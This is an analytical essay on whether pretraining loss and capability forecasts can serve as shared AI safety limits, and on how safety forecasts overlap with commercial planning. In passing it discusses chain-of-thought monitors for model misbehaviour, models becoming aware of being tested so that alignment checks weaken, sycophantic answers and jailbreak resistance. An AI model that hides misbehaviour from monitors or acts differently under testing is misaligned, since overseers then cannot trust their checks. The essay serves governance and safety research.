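Kaplan examined trends in loss alongside the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of what finished models can do. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many tests into one scale using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models at the same time. As hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, this makes it possible to estimate a model's score from only some of the tests.

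A common formula in this kind of analysis is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the test's difficulty and s sets how sharply the score rises with ability. If s is 1, an easy test has a difficulty of 1 and a hard one has a difficulty of 3 (invented values), models would score as follows:

| Model's ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12% |
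| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% |
| 6 | 99% | 95% |

A model that scored 73% on the easy test and another that scored 27% on the hard one would both have an ability of 2. The easy test barely distinguishes between very strong models, because an ability of 5 already gives a score of about 98%. Epoch therefore has to keep adding harder tests.

The index includes the effects of reinforcement learning, because it is calculated from finished models' test scores. But a developer can't measure it before or during pretraining, and it doesn't measure abilities that no test covers. The index is also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154.0, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. If companies had agreed on a limit of 155, nobody could have said with confidence whether this model had crossed it. Epoch has since changed its statistical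 method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ. A 15-point gain at one level needn't represent the same improvement as a 15-point gain at another, because the step sizes depend on the statistical model. A regulator could still use the index to rank models, but should be wary of setting limits at equal intervals and assuming that each step adds the same risk.

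Spacing limits at equal steps in loss is no better, because nobody knows the irreducible loss, the floor below which loss can't fall. Suppose loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. This removes 23% of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65. Under L = aC^b + c with b = −0.1, this fall would take about 14 times as much compute in the first case and about 2,700 times as much in the second. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller falls in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. If so, later limits would have to be closer together.

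The two measures clearly diverged in 2024 and 2025. Epoch found that the best ECI score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers started to rely more on reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* attributes this acceleration to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had a similar one only in late 2025. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved during most of its own acceleration, so a limit based only on loss would have had little effect on it.

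A loss curve may still help to explain why progress has sped up. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought AI's contributions to research probably explained most of the speedup. Nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic got the benefits of reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, Anthropic's ECI could have risen faster without its loss falling any faster. A faster fall in loss over the same period would be harder to explain this way, though it could come from larger training runs as well as from AI's contributions.

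### A shared test and a shared unit

Kaplan plotted Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses on separate charts, and both fall over time. Readers can compare the shapes of the curves, but they would need both models' results on the same text and in the same unit to tell which company had the better pretrained model.

Developers would first have to agree on a test and keep its text secret so that nobody trained on it. An independent body could hold the test and replace it from time to time. Each time, it would need to run several older models on both versions, or a change in difficulty might look like progress.

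The text must also be long enough to measure the loss precisely. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the tokens are independent, the average over 10,000 tokens has a standard error of 0.015. With a million tokens, it is 0.0015. Tokens in the same document aren't independent, so the uncertainty is larger. This uncertainty matters less when comparing two models on the same text, since their losses tend to be high on the same passages, but it matters more when comparing one model with a limit set at an exact loss.

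Different tokenizers make the raw numbers impossible to compare. Take a million bytes of code, where a byte is roughly one character:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Total loss | 200,000 | 192,000 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.277 |

Company B's model has a higher loss per token because each token covers more text, but it predicts the whole passage better. The last row corrects for the difference in token length by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, then by 0.693 to convert it into bits. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested bits per byte as a common unit in his response to OpenAI.

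Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test text and used the same tokenizer, so Suleyman could report a directly comparable loss for its MAI-2 model without the correction. That loss was 0.819, about the same as that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called Microsoft's access a special case.

Even with a common unit, differences in training data affect the comparison. A model trained mostly on code will have a lower loss on a code test. OpenAI's models may also have an advantage on OpenAI's code, even if the test files are kept out of training, because they may have learned from similar files. A fairer test would cover many kinds of text from many sources. Developers would have to agree on how much weight to give each kind, and each would have a reason to favor more weight for the kinds its own models were bad at, since a higher loss would leave it further from the limit.

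### Deciding when a developer has crossed the limit

Suppose the companies overcome these problems and set a first limit at a loss of 0.70. They could apply it to the forecast made before a run, to checkpoints during the run, or to the finished pretrained model.

If the limit applies to the forecast loss, a developer can stop before it spends money on the full training run. Kaplan says that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, which is one reason he calls it "an excellent research tool". But the forecasts in most of Marin's published results had errors of up to 1%, and with an error of that size, a forecast of 0.705 means the final loss could be anywhere between 0.698 and 0.712. Developers would need a safety margin, and someone outside the company would have to check the small runs used to make the forecast.

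Checkpoints are easier to verify. An evaluator working inside the company could run the test at set intervals and stop training if the loss got too close to 0.70. The intervals would need to be shorter towards the end of the run, because loss often drops quickly when the developer lowers the learning rate. An evaluator who saw a loss of 0.73 shortly before that drop could easily underestimate how far the loss would fall.

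The simplest approach is to wait until the model is finished, but by then the developer has already crossed the limit. It could agree not to use the model, but it would have a strong incentive to break that agreement. A rule that applied only to public releases would be weaker still. It wouldn't cover internal models, such as the one in OpenAI's own graph, so a developer could use a more advanced model internally to design the next one.

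The companies would also need to agree on the conditions for continuing. Pachocki suggests one condition could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. But the companies would have to define what counts as a successor and how to test it. If a new monitor caught 95% of planted misbehaviour, they would have to decide whether that was good enough and whether real misbehaviour resembles the planted kind. Without an agreed answer, each developer could decide for itself when it was ready.

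Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone judges when the work is done. The essay still argues that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

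A loss limit could be easier to verify than a postponed start date, because an evaluator with access to the model can repeat the measurement. Customers can't repeat it, since they normally use a model that has been through reinforcement learning and don't see all the probabilities it assigns. The evaluator would therefore need the pretrained version, and would also need training logs and records of computer use to check that the company hadn't secretly trained another model. Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and they could make these checks if they had enough access.

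Developers could also evade the limit while technically complying with it. Pachocki admits that new methods can blur the line between pretraining and later stages. A company might end what it calls pretraining at 0.71, then train the model on another few trillion tokens under a different name. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover every stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Even then, a company could remove code from the training mix to raise the measured loss on a code test, and add it back later.

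### Two laboratories with the same loss

Two hypothetical laboratories, North and South, have each trained a model to a loss of 0.72, so neither has reached a limit of 0.70. North then gives its model 10,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on computer-security tasks, and South gives its model 1,000,000. In this example, both models follow the S-shaped curve that researchers have fitted to this kind of training, with a starting success rate of 10%, a ceiling of 80% and a halfway point at 100,000 GPU-hours.

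| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 GPU-hours | 1,000,000 GPU-hours |
| Success rate at breaking into test networks | 16% | 74% |
| Allowed by the loss limit | Yes | Yes |

Now suppose North trains a better model, with a loss of 0.69. This raises the starting success rate to 12% and the ceiling to 85%. The new model succeeds 19% of the time with the same 10,000 GPU-hours. The limit would stop North, whose model is still poor at hacking, and allow South to continue.

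Pachocki might reply that the limit is meant to restrict what a model could become. North, or someone who stole its new model, could later give the model as much reinforcement learning as South used, and it would then succeed 78% of the time. The lower loss might also bring abilities that neither laboratory has thought to test for. These are good reasons to restrict North, but they don't justify leaving South unrestricted.

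Companies already do something like this with models they didn't pretrain. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a programming model that the company made by giving more reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. By Cognition's own figures, the success rate rose from 44.2% to 50.0% on one programming test and from 68.5% to 73.0% on another. The two models share the same pretraining, so a limit on pretraining loss would apply equally to both. The gains are much smaller than in the invented case, partly because Kimi K3 had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

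In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs. He cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits while companies turned to other ways of improving their models. OpenAI's curve is evidence against such a limit, since its pretraining improved rapidly in 2026. The shift to other methods remains a serious problem for any rule that measures only pretraining.

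Pachocki's proposal allows for this by basing limits on "perplexity and other measurements", though he doesn't specify the others. One option is to stop a developer if either its pretraining loss or its score on a set of dangerous tasks crosses a threshold. South would then have to stop because of its hacking score. The scheme would still miss an untested dangerous ability that came from reinforcement learning, but it would be much harder to get around than a limit on loss alone.

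### What competitors learn from the curves

Pachocki says OpenAI hesitated to publish the figures because they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he decided that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. This is a marked change from the secrecy Hao described at the company in 2020.

Rivals can learn from a list of losses that a much lower loss is achievable, which makes a large investment less risky, even though they can't copy the training method from it. Before November, an executive at another company might have concluded from the disappointing GPT-4.5 that pretraining was no longer worth the investment. OpenAI's curve is strong evidence that it is. Raschka drew this conclusion on the day of the post and expects the big laboratories to keep investing in pretraining.

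Developers who are behind may gain more from published loss curves than those in the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. They benefit from training on American models' answers, from leaked or published techniques, and from efficiency gains that others have already proved. A loss curve alone would add only a little to this, because it doesn't identify any technique. It would add more if published with the compute figures that Raschka and other outsiders would like to see, because a rival could then estimate how efficient OpenAI's methods were and how much it might have to spend to catch up.

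Anthropic had been more guarded earlier in November. It let METR examine internal data for the report on Anthropic's rate of progress, but removed many details before publication. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drove the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the deletions made METR's work harder to check.

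Publishing a loss curve a month later is compatible with this position, because the curve shows how fast progress is, but not what causes it. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that METR's unredacted report already contained Anthropic's training losses. He argued that these losses couldn't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish its own. Mowshowitz thought securities law might prevent Anthropic from releasing its training losses before 14 December, because it had just listed its shares, but Kaplan's article came out ten days earlier.

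### Support for publishing, but no agreed limit

Most of the early responses praised OpenAI for releasing the data. Cotra called loss "a natural metric to track" and to set limits around, and hoped other companies would publish their own data. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thanked the company and noted that it had shared more than Anthropic. Suleyman said Microsoft fully supported the transparency initiative. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds some reservations, including a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

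Publishing a past loss is much easier than promising to stop at a future one. Microsoft reported a number but didn't commit to a limit. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), neither OpenAI's post nor TechCrunch's coverage of it described any other developer as agreeing to the proposal. OpenAI hadn't set a first limit for itself or a date for agreeing on one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether Anthropic, now a publicly traded company, and developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap.

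Mowshowitz wants every leading developer to publish its losses, even if outsiders can't yet compare them between companies, because the trend within each company is the most useful part at first. Publishing them would take little effort to arrange and would let outsiders see an acceleration like OpenAI's while it was happening, but they would still have to decide how to respond. To set a limit, the companies would have to choose a threshold, and each of them knows from its own forecasts roughly when its next model would reach it.

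## Whether the safety use can be separated from the planning use

Pachocki wants developers to use training loss to slow development, but publishing OpenAI's training losses also gave competitors a reason to invest. If forecasts of danger always encourage investment, anyone who improves them also helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. If only some do, a government or a cautious developer could support the ones that mainly help safety.

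### Two forecasts from the same runs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could break into a well-defended network. It extrapolates the losses and hacking scores of its small models to 10²⁶. This also gives it a rough forecast of how good the model will be overall, which is most of what it needs to decide whether the run is worth the money. The developer could delete the overall forecast, but anybody with the results of the small runs could quickly recreate it.

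*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes prediction so broadly that the safety and planning uses are both examples of the same problem. A forecaster takes facts about an AI system and its situation and tries to predict a measurable outcome, such as performance or safety. In one of the paper's ten examples, a company predicts its next model's performance from compute, model size and amount of text. In another, a company predicts whether a model's answer to a prompt will break its safety rules, so that it can reject the prompt. The paper argues that trust, control and safety all depend on predictability, so researchers should put it ahead of performance. But if researchers get better at prediction in general, companies planning their next models will benefit too.

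A harsher argument is that scaling laws help planners more than they help safety teams. Ganguli and colleagues argue that average performance is easier to predict than specific abilities, so the company can forecast its profits better than it can forecast the danger.

Scaling laws may well help planning more than safety, but this doesn't follow from the fact that the planning and safety forecasts use the same runs. If hacking ability always rose in step with average ability, a developer still couldn't make one forecast without the other, but both would be equally accurate. Scaling laws help planning more only if dangerous abilities depart from the average in ways that are hard to predict.

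There is good evidence that dangerous abilities sometimes depart from the general capability curve, which weakens the argument that safety forecasting can't be separated from planning. If hacking ability doesn't follow the curve, for example, the forecaster needs other evidence, such as specific hacking tests or experts' worked solutions. That evidence is less useful for deciding how large a model to train. The more closely a danger follows general ability, the easier it is to forecast from a scaling law and the harder it is to separate that forecast from planning.

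The two users also differ less than the harsher argument implies. A company that sells a programming assistant needs a forecast of programming ability specifically, and a safety team can start hiring testers based on a general forecast.

### How closely safety scores follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this relationship for many common safety tests. They wanted to know whether developers could improve their safety scores simply by building more capable models, and then present the result as progress on safety. Their method has four steps:

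1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them on a common scale.
2. Use principal component analysis, as Ruan and colleagues did, to calculate a single "capabilities score" for each model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between models.
3. Score the same models on safety tests, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always means safer.
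4. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

If there are no ties, the formula for this correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σ means adding up over all the models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for general ability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%.

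The researchers also calculated the correlation between safety scores and training compute, for the 21 models whose compute they knew or could estimate.

| What a high score means | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% | 83% |
| Answers graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 78% | 77% |
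| Gives answers that people prefer (Chatbot Arena) | 62% | 62% |
| Avoids stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 29% | 3% |
| Resists harmful requests with computer-generated suffixes (GCG) | −28% | −9% |
| Resists manipulative prompts written by people | −31% | −15% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks (WMDP) | −86% | −86% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% | −91% |

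For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. They conclude that around half of the safety tests they examined largely measure general ability. GPQA is an obvious example. Researchers use it to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but a model gets a high score just by knowing more science.

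The researchers considered the weapons tests much less open to misuse, because a more capable model normally gets a worse safety score on them. But a correlation of −88% ties knowledge of biological weapons to general ability about as closely as one of 88% would, so a forecaster who can predict a model's rank in general ability can make a good guess at its rank in weapons knowledge. That guess is useful as a warning, but it is very hard to separate from a forecast of commercial value.

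By contrast, resistance to computer-generated attacks had almost no correlation with compute. Forecasting it would therefore do little to help a planner choose a model's size, but a safety team also couldn't forecast it by extending a compute curve. The team would need another basis, such as the trend as the number of queries grows, which Jones and colleagues used to forecast rare harmful answers.

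A high correlation between rankings doesn't show that a forecaster could predict when an ability will appear. Suppose five models, ordered from least to most capable overall, succeed at an attack 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 60% of the time. The rankings by general ability and by success at the attack match perfectly, but a forecaster who saw only the first four results would not have predicted 60%.

The models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of 2024. Almost any knowledge test will separate models that differ so much in ability. Among leading models of similar ability, weapons knowledge might depend much more on differences in training data. The weapons tests consist of questions about relevant knowledge, so they don't measure whether a model could help carry out an attack from beginning to end.

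Later training can change the relationship too. In the NeurIPS conference version of their paper, Ren and colleagues report how well models resisted direct requests for harmful help. More capable pretrained models resisted less, with a correlation of −0.51, but among chat models, which had been trained further, the correlation was 0.08. A model's willingness to help with harm is therefore easier to separate from its general ability than its knowledge of how to cause harm is.

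### Differential progress

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an idea known as differential technological development. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) apply a similar idea to AI safety research in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They warn that safety work can make models more capable as a side effect, which they call "capabilities externalities". Greater capability can help or harm safety, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but is also more useful to somebody with bad intentions.

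They prefer ways of improving a model's score on a safety measure that don't also make the model generally more capable, because the benefit is clearer. In one of their examples, researchers who try to make a model more truthful may mostly make it more accurate, which companies want anyway. Working on honesty, or on whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right, could have a clearer effect on safety.

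Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring two things for each new method: how much it improves safety and how much it improves general ability. Here is how this could work for two invented forecasting methods:

| | Error in forecasting a hacking score | Compute saved through better planning |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 20 percentage points | None |
| New method P | 12 points | 30% |
| New method Q | 15 points | 1% |

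Method P forecasts more accurately than Method Q. But if it also lets a developer reach the same loss with 30% less compute, the developer can use its original budget to train a model with about 1.4 times the effective compute. The safety team would then get a more accurate warning, but the model would also be more dangerous. Method Q barely changes the developer's plans, so its effect on safety is easier to defend.

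Nobody has published this comparison for real forecasting methods. Forecasting papers usually report prediction error, and some estimate how well the method works for choosing between training runs, but they don't usually estimate how much better prepared a safety team would be with the forecast. That would be harder to measure because it depends on whether the team acts differently after seeing the forecast.

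Hendrycks and Mazeika also answer three objections, each of which has a counterpart in forecasting:

| Objection | Their reply | How it applies to forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers need more capable models to study some long-term safety problems. | Plenty of other safety problems need work, and the rest of the field will build those models anyway. | Outsiders can forecast from models that companies have already released, though they can't use this to check a forecast for a secret model. |
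| A well-intentioned group must stay ahead of less careful competitors. | It is very doubtful that one group can keep a large lead, and spending more on safety may reduce risk more. | A cautious company can't assume that better planning will benefit only itself. |
| Safety work may create false confidence, so that companies release models sooner. | The field should guard against this, as other industries do. | A forecast that a model will be harmless could lead a company to test it less. |

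The last objection is especially serious for forecasting. A company can use a reassuring forecast to justify going ahead, and a forecast based on small models may be reassuring only because those models couldn't yet do the dangerous task.

### Whether companies would have developed the method anyway

Even if a forecast of danger always helps planners, it does little harm if they would soon have got the same help elsewhere. A company about to spend millions on a training run it can't repeat has reason to predict the result, whether or not it cares about safety. On this view, safety-minded researchers gave planners little extra help by working on scaling laws.

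Hendrycks and Mazeika write that work on general capabilities is "obviously not neglected", which is one premise of this argument. They take it as a reason for safety researchers to work on something else, but someone defending the early scaling research could use it to argue that the research did little harm. The two conclusions are compatible, because if a field is so crowded that one more researcher hardly speeds it up, joining it is also a poor way to improve safety.

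The history supports both sides. Baidu's researchers published a scaling-law paper before OpenAI did, and Anthropic's founders recall that before they developed their own scaling laws, compute for the largest models was already growing tenfold each year. Companies were evidently willing to spend much more on compute without a precise formula. But that trend covered the largest AI models of all kinds, so it doesn't show that anyone would have spent as much on a language model without such a formula.

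On the other side, members of OpenAI's safety team helped develop the scaling laws and then used them to justify GPT-3. *The Scaling Paradox*, a 2025 essay from the research non-profit Forethought, reports that most AI researchers before the 2020s were looking for better designs rather than larger models. It also reports that Dario Amodei and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever have both said that discovering the laws led them to enlarge their models so quickly.

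*Just Pivot to AI* quotes Anthropic's recollection that in 2019, logical reasoning, long-term memory and several other abilities still seemed like "walls" that might slow or stop progress. Such doubts would have made an expensive bet on scale hard to justify without a scaling curve. However, all these accounts come from people who helped make the discovery and may overestimate its importance.

If these predictions did speed up AI progress, it is unclear by how much. In the forum discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one participant estimated that ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's level one or two years later. Another replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard collection of text. If that's right, a trend in perplexity may be a poor guide to how early GPT-3 arrived.

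If GPT-3 arrived one or two years early, as estimated, scaling laws sped it up by at most that much. Suppose it came 18 months early, and there is a 50% chance that OpenAI would have built it at the same time without scaling laws. The laws then sped it up by an expected nine months. If there is also a one-in-three chance that commercial researchers would have produced equally convincing laws just as soon, the safety-minded researchers account for six of those months. These probabilities are invented, but any real estimate would need probabilities of this kind.

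Internal budget proposals from 2018 to 2021 could largely settle how much scaling laws led companies to train larger models. If managers at several companies cited a scaling curve when they approved larger runs, the curve probably influenced them. If they cited GPT-3's results instead, scaling laws affected them mainly through OpenAI's decision to build GPT-3. Researchers could also compare companies that had done their own scaling studies with companies that hadn't. Publicly known dates are much less useful, because OpenAI published its scaling laws and announced GPT-3 within a few months of each other.

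The safety-minded researchers may not have done this work for safety. The surviving accounts mostly describe them using the curves to plan larger models. If they did speed up AI, that may show that safety-minded people can be very good at capabilities research, but it wouldn't show that forecasting harm speeds up AI.

For new research, the strength of the counterfactual reply depends on the method. Every leading developer can already predict loss, so another safety paper on it would probably change few training plans. Methods for predicting the results of reinforcement learning are newer and less settled, so a safety researcher who improved them could affect those plans much more.

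### Measuring a safeguard with a scaling law

A safety team can use a scaling law to predict how well a safeguard will work, rather than how dangerous a model will be. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* for a method that removes unwanted knowledge from the training text. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous abilities. They aimed to make the models bad at medicine without making them worse at related subjects such as biology.

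A small classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) marked the medical tokens. Neither version of the method trained the model to predict these tokens, but one left them in the model's input and the other replaced them with a blank marker. The researchers compared both versions with the usual approach of removing whole documents. Removing single tokens keeps more of the non-medical text, since about half the tokens in the documents marked as medical weren't medical.

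The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, with and without filtering, and measured their loss on medical articles. They then asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do as badly as the filtered one.

Suppose that an unfiltered model has a medical loss of 3.00, and that each tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by 10%:

| Compute used by the unfiltered model | Medical loss |
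|---|---|
| Full amount | 3.00 |
| One tenth | 3.30 |
| One hundredth | 3.63 |
| One thousandth | 3.99 |

If a filtered model trained with the full amount of compute has a medical loss of 3.99, filtering has caused a 1,000-fold slowdown on medical text, because an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with a thousandth of the compute.

For their largest model, Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold when they replaced medical tokens, and of about 30-fold when they removed whole documents. The larger figure is less certain because they seem to have extended the unfiltered curve beyond its data to get it. If the amount of text grew in proportion to model size, their largest model used about 900 times as much compute as their smallest, so an unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be much smaller than any they trained. The 30-fold figure is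 well within the range of their data.

Other results support the conclusion that token filtering works much better, even if the exact number is wrong. Models trained this way scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and did not get noticeably worse at subjects outside biology and medicine. Their free-form answers to medical questions were at least ten times less likely to be correct, according to another AI model that graded them.

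A safety team could use the slowdown to estimate whether a filtered model would be dangerous. Suppose unfiltered models become dangerous at 10²⁴ operations, and a developer plans a run of 10²⁶. With a 30-fold slowdown, the filtered model would have the dangerous knowledge of an unfiltered model trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the danger threshold. With a 7,000-fold slowdown, the equivalent is 1.4 × 10²² operations, far below the threshold.

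This calculation assumes that the slowdown will be at least as large in the bigger run. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging. But Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the classifier misses, or from material a user supplies in the prompt. They also measured medical knowledge, and a weapons programme requires other skills.

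A planner could use parts of the same experiment. The curve for unfiltered models is an ordinary scaling law for medical text, so a company building a medical assistant could use it to set a budget. The company could also use the slowdown to estimate how valuable medical text is. If leaving out medical text affects medical loss as much as losing most of the compute, licensing more medical text may be a better investment than buying chips.

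The results for weapons-related text would be much less useful to a planner, because few customers need a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent. The two uses are harder to separate when information has both harmful and legitimate applications, as much of virology does. The developer would then have to weigh the safety benefit against the lost sales, and would use the same curves to estimate both. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users.

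The experiment also shows why some safety decisions have to be made before a model is trained. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model has missed the best time to filter the data.

### Precision, timing and access

Someone who wants to limit a forecast's planning value can start by predicting something planners care less about. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of six self-driving systems that perform equally well on average, though some do badly mainly on winding roads and others mainly in fog. An investor may care mostly about the average, but a safety team needs to know which roads and weather to avoid. Forecasts of rare harmful answers and OpenAI's Deployment Simulation are similarly specific. They can still help a company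 improve its product, but they don't help it decide how large a model to pretrain.

An imprecise forecast can also be more useful for safety than for planning. Suppose a forecaster expects models to cross a threshold for hacking ability between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ training operations. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations has good reason to prepare its testers and safeguards. But the forecast is too imprecise to help the developer choose between that run and one of 3 × 10²⁵.

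This works less well for companies that haven't yet decided whether to invest. In the film-recommendation example, Ganguli and colleagues could be wrong by a factor of ten and still give a company the right advice. A vague prediction that larger models will soon do much valuable work could be enough to bring in a new competitor. If the developer made the vague forecast from its own small runs, it can also make a precise one.

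A forecast made after the company has committed its training budget can't influence that budget, but it can still give the safety team several months to prepare. By then, the company may be much less willing to cancel the run, and it may be too late to change the training data. The separation between the safety and planning uses is also temporary, because the company can use what it learned when it plans the next model.

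Who makes and keeps the forecast could matter more. An auditor could test the developer's small models on secret hacking tasks without giving the developer the scores. A regulator could do this for several companies and see which was closest to a threshold. But the information wouldn't be perfectly safe with either. Auditors depend on developers for access and often for payment, and a government may want its own country's companies to win.

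A developer can publish evidence that its forecasts are accurate without publishing the information rivals need, as OpenAI did when it showed only relative compute for GPT-4.

### An illustration: a sealed forecast

The following arrangement is invented, but it combines several of these choices.

In January, a developer commits to a budget for a large run and gives an auditor its small models. The auditor tests them on secret hacking tasks and forecasts that the large model will solve 40% of them, with an 80% range from 25% to 55%. The agreed threshold is 30%. The auditor seals the forecast and publishes its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. If anybody altered the document, the code would change.

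In February, before training begins, the auditor tells the developer only that it must have stronger safeguards by halfway through training. The developer doesn't learn the predicted score or see the tasks. In September, after the model's release, the auditor opens the forecast and publishes it next to the actual score. Anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the forecast hasn't been changed.

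The forecast affects a safety decision, and competitors can't use it to plan while it is sealed. The public eventually learns how accurate it was. If the auditor did this for ten models, others could use its record to judge its next forecast.

The developer can still make plans under this arrangement. It trained the small models itself, so it can predict the large model's loss and average score without the auditor. It can also learn from the auditor's instruction. Suppose the developer thought there was a 50% chance that the model would cross the threshold, and the auditor is right 80% of the time in either direction. If the auditor then tells it to use stronger safeguards, the developer should raise its estimate to 80%. Since skill at hacking usually comes with skill at programming, the higher estimate also suggests that the model will be more commercially valuable.

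The auditor could avoid revealing its forecast by demanding the same safeguards for every large run, but that rule wouldn't require a forecast. If the safeguards depend on the forecast, the auditor's instructions will reveal something about it to the developer.

### The main methods compared

The answers in this table are judgements about how people would normally use each method. "Training plan" means decisions about whether to train a model, how large to make it, and what methods and data to use.

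| Method | Would the result change a training plan? | Would it change a safety decision? | Who can run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting loss from small runs | Yes. Developers use it to choose size, data and design. | Sometimes. It can give a general warning or support a limit, but it doesn't identify a danger. | Developers, and others who can afford a series of training runs |
| Predicting task scores from training experiments | Yes, especially for average scores | Sometimes, if small models already show some of the dangerous ability | Mostly developers |
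| Predicting reward during reinforcement learning | Yes. It helps developers choose a recipe and decide how long to train. | Only if the team also tracks dangerous tasks | Mostly developers |
| Comparing the scores of released models | A little. It can guide later training and set targets, but gives little help with pretraining. | Yes, for general preparation, though not for abilities that nobody tests | Anyone with access to the models or their scores |
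| Extending trends by release date | Rarely. A company might use it to see what it must match. | Yes, though the range of dates is often too wide to be much help | Anyone |
| Estimating rare harmful answers | Hardly ever | Yes. It can affect refusals, monitoring and release. | Developers most cheaply, and outsiders at greater cost |
| Simulating deployment with old conversations | Not for pretraining, but it can guide later training | Yes. It can delay a release or lead to a fix. | Developers with user data, and outsiders less accurately |
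| Measuring the compute slowdown from filtered data | Yes, if a planner uses it to value data | Yes. It can help decide what to filter before training starts. | Anyone who can train small models |
| Publishing past losses | Yes, for competitors deciding whether to invest | Possibly, if developers agree on a limit | Only developers can supply the figures, but anyone can analyse them |
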